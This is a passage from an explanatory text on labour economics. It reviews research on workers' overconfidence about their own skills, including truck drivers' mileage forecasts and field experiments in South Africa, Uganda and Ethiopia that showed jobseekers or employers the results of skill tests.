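Welfare here combines a driver's actual earnings, at the firm and elsewhere, with a money value for how much they like or dislike the job. If drivers predicted their mileage accurately, their welfare would rise by about 5% because those who would do better elsewhere would leave sooner. The firm would lose nearly three quarters of its profit, since it would already have paid to train the drivers who left.

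The firm loses $2,957 per driver, more than the $2,592 the driver gains, but Hoffman and Burks draw no conclusion about total welfare because the combined effect is more sensitive to the model's assumptions than either figure is.

In the companion paper's simulations, adding the one-year penalty raised profit per driver from $3,123 to $4,907 and lowered welfare from $57,933 to $54,840. The firm thus appears to gain at least as much from drivers' mistaken beliefs as from the penalty. The comparison is rough because the two papers report different profits for the same contract.

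The results depend heavily on the model's assumption that drivers correctly judge what they could earn elsewhere. If they overestimated those earnings as much as their pay at the firm, their overconfidence would not keep them from leaving. Similarly, a recruit who expects to do equally well in every job won't accept a bonus contract that costs the employer less.

Hoffman and Burks offer several reasons to think that drivers overestimate their prospects at the firm more than their prospects elsewhere. Drivers' estimates of what they would have earned without joining were no higher than the earnings of similar people in a national survey, and had little connection with their mileage forecasts. People also tend to choose the job in which they expect to do best, which is often the one where they overestimate themselves most. Finally, only 12% of leavers who answered an exit survey had gone to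 another long-haul job. Most other American jobs don't pay by output, so drivers who overestimate their mileage have less reason to overestimate what they would earn in those jobs.

The simulations also leave out drivers' choice of effort and assume that the same people would take the job even if their beliefs were accurate. Some might refuse it unless the firm paid more per mile, which would further help drivers and reduce profits.

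All these estimates come from truck drivers, mostly at one firm. Pay by the mile makes the mistake easy to measure, but salaried employees could also stay too long if they overestimated their chance of promotion. Correcting everyone's beliefs would not necessarily make drivers better off. Training would become less profitable, so firms might offer less of it, and people who could not afford a private course might never become drivers. Hoffman and Burks could not estimate how many training places would disappear, because their data came mainly from one firm.

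## South African jobseekers who were shown their skill test results

Hoffman and Burks could only simulate what would happen if truck drivers judged themselves accurately from the start. In *Job Search and Hiring with Limited Information about Workseekers’ Skills*, Carranza, Garlick and colleagues (2022) used a field experiment in Johannesburg to change what jobseekers knew about their own skills. They tested young jobseekers, told some of them their results, and varied whether employers could trust those results. This let them separate the effects of jobseekers' limited information about their skills from the effects of employers' limited information.

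### Three groups of jobseekers

The 6,891 participants came through the Harambee Youth Employment Accelerator, an organisation that matches inexperienced young South Africans with employers. Their average age was 24, and 99% had finished secondary school. Seventy percent had worked at some point, but only 9% had held a long-term job. Nearly all were looking for work, and they spent an average of 17 hours a week searching.

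Each participant took tests of communication, numeracy, focus, grit, planning and concept formation (spotting patterns, as in an intelligence test). Before anyone saw their results, the researchers asked participants whether they had placed in the top, middle or bottom third on three of the tests. Only 8% were right about all three, and 29% were wrong about all three. Random guessing would be right about all three 4% of the time and wrong about all three 30% of the time. Participants who were wrong mostly overestimated themselves, with 22% of all participants placing themselves too high on every test and only 1% too low on every test.

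The researchers then randomly assigned whole testing days to different treatments. One group of 2,247 people received a public certificate showing which third they had placed in for each skill. It carried their name, their national identity number and the logos of Harambee and the World Bank, and they got 20 colour copies and an electronic version to send to employers. A second group of 2,114 received the same results privately, on a single black-and-white sheet with no name or logo. A third group of 2,274 took the tests but never learned their results. Three to four months later, the researchers reached 96% of participants by phone.

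| | No results | Private results | Public certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the six test results that people judged correctly | 39% | 51% | 55% |
| Looked mainly for jobs that valued their best skill | 16% | 20% | 21% |
| Had a job | 31% | 32% | 36% |
| Weekly earnings, compared with no results | – | +16% | +34% |
| Hourly pay, compared with no results | – | +9% | +20% |

The private results' effect on employment was too small to distinguish from zero. The other effects in the table were statistically significant.

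The two groups that saw their results learned about the same amount from them. A text-message survey two or three days after the tests found no difference between the groups' beliefs, so the small gap in the table probably arose because people with the private sheet forgot more. Both groups also redirected their search to the same extent and searched equally hard. The four-percentage-point difference in employment therefore comes mainly from employers being able to see and trust the results.

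Comparing the jobseekers who got private results with those who got none shows roughly what people gained from knowing their own skills better. The comparison is rough because 29% of the private group said they had used their sheet in an application, compared with 70% of the public group. But none of the 15 hiring managers the researchers interviewed would have found the private group's sheet credible, and that group's gain in earnings came from people who hadn't used it. The earnings evidence is only suggestive, because those people may have differed from the others in other ways.

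About four fifths of the public group's gain in earnings came from more people having work. Among people who had jobs, the private results raised earnings about as much as the public certificate did. This suggests that showing employers the results helped people get hired, and that knowing their own skills better helped them find better-paid work.

### Telling only the employer

Carranza and colleagues sent 3,992 applications to 998 real vacancies, using the CVs of 717 participants, to see how employers respond to certificates when applicants' behaviour stays the same. Each vacancy received four applications, either one or three of which included a public certificate.

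When only one applicant had a certificate, that applicant's chance of an interview rose by about 1 percentage point, from a base of 8.7%. When three applicants had certificates, the advantage disappeared. Both estimates are imprecise. The researchers also could not observe job offers, so they could not tell whether employers chose better among the people they interviewed, which might happen even if the number of interviews did not rise.

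Employers could have responded to the logos on the certificates, or to the initiative that applicants showed by taking the tests. To check, the researchers gave another 254 jobseekers certificates that were identical to the public ones but left out the results, so neither the jobseekers nor employers learned them. These certificates improved a combined measure of employment and pay by only a quarter as much as the public ones did, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

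The main experiment had no group in which employers knew the test results but jobseekers did not. It therefore shows that both sides lacked information, but not whether the effect of informing both is larger than the sum of the effects of informing each alone.

### Mistaking one's strongest skill

In most of the earlier models, a less able worker gains by passing for an able one. Workers have less reason to lie when their type is their strongest skill. Suppose someone who is better with figures produces and earns 2 as a cashier and 1 as a receptionist, while someone who is better at communicating produces and earns 1 as a cashier and 2 as a receptionist. Neither gains by imitating the other, so the self-selection constraint holds without a special contract. An employer could ask workers which skill is their strongest, but the answer is useful only if they know.

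Kiss, Garlick and colleagues (2024) found in *Jobseekers' Beliefs about Comparative Advantage and (Mis)Directed Search* that many jobseekers do not know which of their skills is stronger. In 2022, they tested the numeracy and communication skills of 278 Johannesburg jobseekers who ranked higher in one skill than in the other among people from similar backgrounds. Before the tests, 49% correctly identified the skill in which they ranked higher. Random guessing would have given 40%, because believing that they ranked equally in both counted as a mistake.

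About half of the jobseekers then learned their results. All the jobseekers chose one job advertisement from each of 11 pairs, such as one for a store cashier and one for a sales assistant. The jobs in each pair offered similar pay and were about equally attractive, but one needed more numeracy and the other more communication. To encourage honest choices, the researchers promised to submit a real application for one of the pairs without revealing which.

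Jobseekers who had not seen their results chose the job that suited their stronger skill 55% of the time. Seeing the results raised this share by 9 percentage points among those who had misjudged their stronger skill, but not among those who had been right. Records that the researchers later obtained from an online job platform showed a similar shift in applications. On a combined measure of how people directed their search, seeing the results closed about 80% of the gap between those who had misjudged their stronger skill and those who had not.

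Kiss and colleagues compared pay in the private and no-results groups from the earlier experiment. Average weekly earnings were 26% higher in the private group, at about $32 compared with $25 after adjusting for local prices. Carranza and colleagues' figure of 16% describes the same people, but uses a scale similar to a logarithm, which gives more weight to having any earnings and less to the amount. This scale may partly explain the public certificate's larger effect on earnings, since the certificate did more to get people into work, but the scale doesn't explain its larger effect on employment.

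Weekly earnings rose by $7.50 among people who had misjudged their strongest skill and by $2.80 among those who had not. The difference is in the expected direction but not statistically significant, and the researchers had asked about only three of the six skills. The gain came mostly from higher hourly pay in new jobs. Nobody recorded which skills those jobs needed, so the link between better-directed search and higher pay is plausible but unproven.

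The results also lowered people's opinion of their general skill, because most had overrated themselves. This did not make them search less. Kiss and colleagues point out that lower confidence can discourage search, because each application seems less likely to succeed, but can also encourage it, because finding a job seems to require more applications.

### Certificates in Uganda and feedback in Ethiopia

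A certificate can change people's expectations even if they learn nothing about themselves from it. For *Screening and Signalling Non-Cognitive Skills* (2021), Bassi and Nansamba arranged more than 1,200 job interviews in Uganda between small firms and young people who had just finished vocational training. In a random half of the interviews, the firm and the applicant both saw a certificate rating the applicant's communication, willingness to help others, trustworthiness, creativity and attendance.

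Over the next two years, workers with certificates expected to earn 7% more than those without. Bassi and Nansamba attribute this to workers thinking they could now prove their skills more easily, not to a change in what they believed about those skills. Workers with certificates were no more likely to have a job, but those who worked earned 11% more. Since workers and employers saw the same certificate, it is harder to separate the effects of what each group learned than in the Johannesburg study.

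The Ugandan participants had better soft skills than the eligible training graduates. Weaker graduates may have stayed away because they knew their skills were weak, or for other reasons. In Bassi and Nansamba's model, certificates can harm less skilled workers by reducing their chances at better-managed firms, so the average gain might be smaller if everyone had to take part.

In *Feedback, Confidence and Job Search Behavior* (2025), Tekleselassie, Witte and colleagues told jobseekers how their ability compared with that of others. An earlier abstract by Isphording, Hensel and colleagues, *Feedback, Overconfidence and Job Search* (2024), places the study at a skill assessment centre in Addis Ababa and describes the measure as a test of general intelligence. People who had underrated themselves searched harder after the feedback, but those who had overrated themselves did not change their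 behaviour. Jobseekers were willing to pay less for the feedback than it cost. If people have to buy their own test results, those who most overrate themselves may see no reason to do so, like the unsuspecting workers in Balzer and Young's model.

Even people who know their own ability may not apply. In the Ethiopian experiment that paid people to apply, 4,689 jobseekers phoned about a clerical job. J-PAL's *Attracting Talented Workers by Reducing Application Costs in Ethiopia* reports that 41% of callers applied on the normal terms. Paying callers about $4.50 to take the employer's test raised this by 11.5 percentage points, and doubling the wage raised it by 18.7 points. The payment improved the quality of applicants mainly by attracting women, unemployed people and people with less experience. *The Selection of Talent* (Abebe, Caria and Ortiz-Ospina, 2021) estimates that applying tends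 to cost abler jobseekers more, so an able person who doesn't apply may lack money for the trip rather than confidence.

### When a test does the work of a menu

A test can teach workers enough about their own ability for a menu of contracts to sort them. In the sales job, workers with no idea of their ability all chose the bonus contract. If they took a private test that was right 80% of the time, the menu would sort them again, as it would with a hint of the same accuracy, and four in five of those who chose the bonus contract would be able.

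An employer learns from a worker's choice only whether the test result was good or bad, so an employer who can see the result gains nothing more from the menu. Seeing the result can be more informative than offering the menu. If the test is right only 70% of the time, workers with good and bad results both choose the bonus, so their choices reveal nothing, but an employer who sees the results still knows that seven in ten workers with a good one are able.

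Workers' choices remain useful if workers know something the test doesn't measure, such as whether they enjoy talking to strangers. The employer also still has to give people a reason to work hard, because a certificate doesn't satisfy the effort constraint.

Who gains from a test result also depends on who sees it. In the earlier example of a job that costs the worker either 20 or 60, workers signed for 40 when they didn't know their cost and couldn't leave. If only the workers see the results of a perfectly accurate test, the employer has to pay 60 to hire everyone, and low-cost workers get their information rent back. If the employer sees the results too, it can offer 20 to low-cost workers and 60 to the others, which removes the rent and leaves workers worse off than with private results.

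In Johannesburg, the public certificate increased workers' employment more than private results did. The example omits this benefit because its employer hires everybody. Real employers were rejecting most applicants, and a credible result could persuade one to hire someone it would otherwise have turned away. The certificates also covered six skills, and 64% of jobseekers were in the top third for at least one and the bottom third for at least one other. In a related exercise with 69 businesses, employers disagreed about which skill mattered most, so many people could benefit from showing a certificate with mixed results.

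Participants could also keep their certificates private, and those with higher scores were more likely to use them. This is harmless while certificates are rare, but if they became common, employers might assume that anyone who didn't show one had scored badly. People would then have less real choice about revealing their results.

### Workers with more experience

These studies deliberately recruited people who had few ways to learn about their skills or prove them. School marks in South Africa are only weakly related to independently measured skills, and most participants had held only short-term jobs, if any.

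The public certificate appeared to help people less if they had other ways to show what they could do. Its effect on employment was 4.3 percentage points smaller for people who had worked before and 2.7 points smaller for those with education beyond secondary school, but neither difference was statistically significant. It was 7.6 points smaller among people whose background gave them a better chance of finding work, and that difference was significant. Employers may have learned more from experienced people's CVs, so these results don't show that experienced people know their own ability better.

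Jobseekers seem to learn little about their strengths from a few months of experience. Among jobseekers who never saw their results, the share who correctly identified their strongest skill hardly changed over three and a half months, even among those with jobs. Only 3% of jobseekers said they had ever received feedback about their skills after an unsuccessful application.

Years in one job can teach workers more about their ability, but how much they learn depends on the work. Safelite's installers could count the windscreens they fitted, yet the truck drivers still overpredicted their mileage after seeing exact figures for 100 weeks. An experienced applicant for a similar job would probably gain less from a test than these young jobseekers did, because the applicant and the employer could both look at past results. Kiss and colleagues expect the problem to return when people enter unfamiliar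 labour markets, for instance after they migrate or their industry declines. A 50-year-old miner looking for office work may know exactly how good he is at mining but have little idea whether he would do better at bookkeeping or on the front desk.
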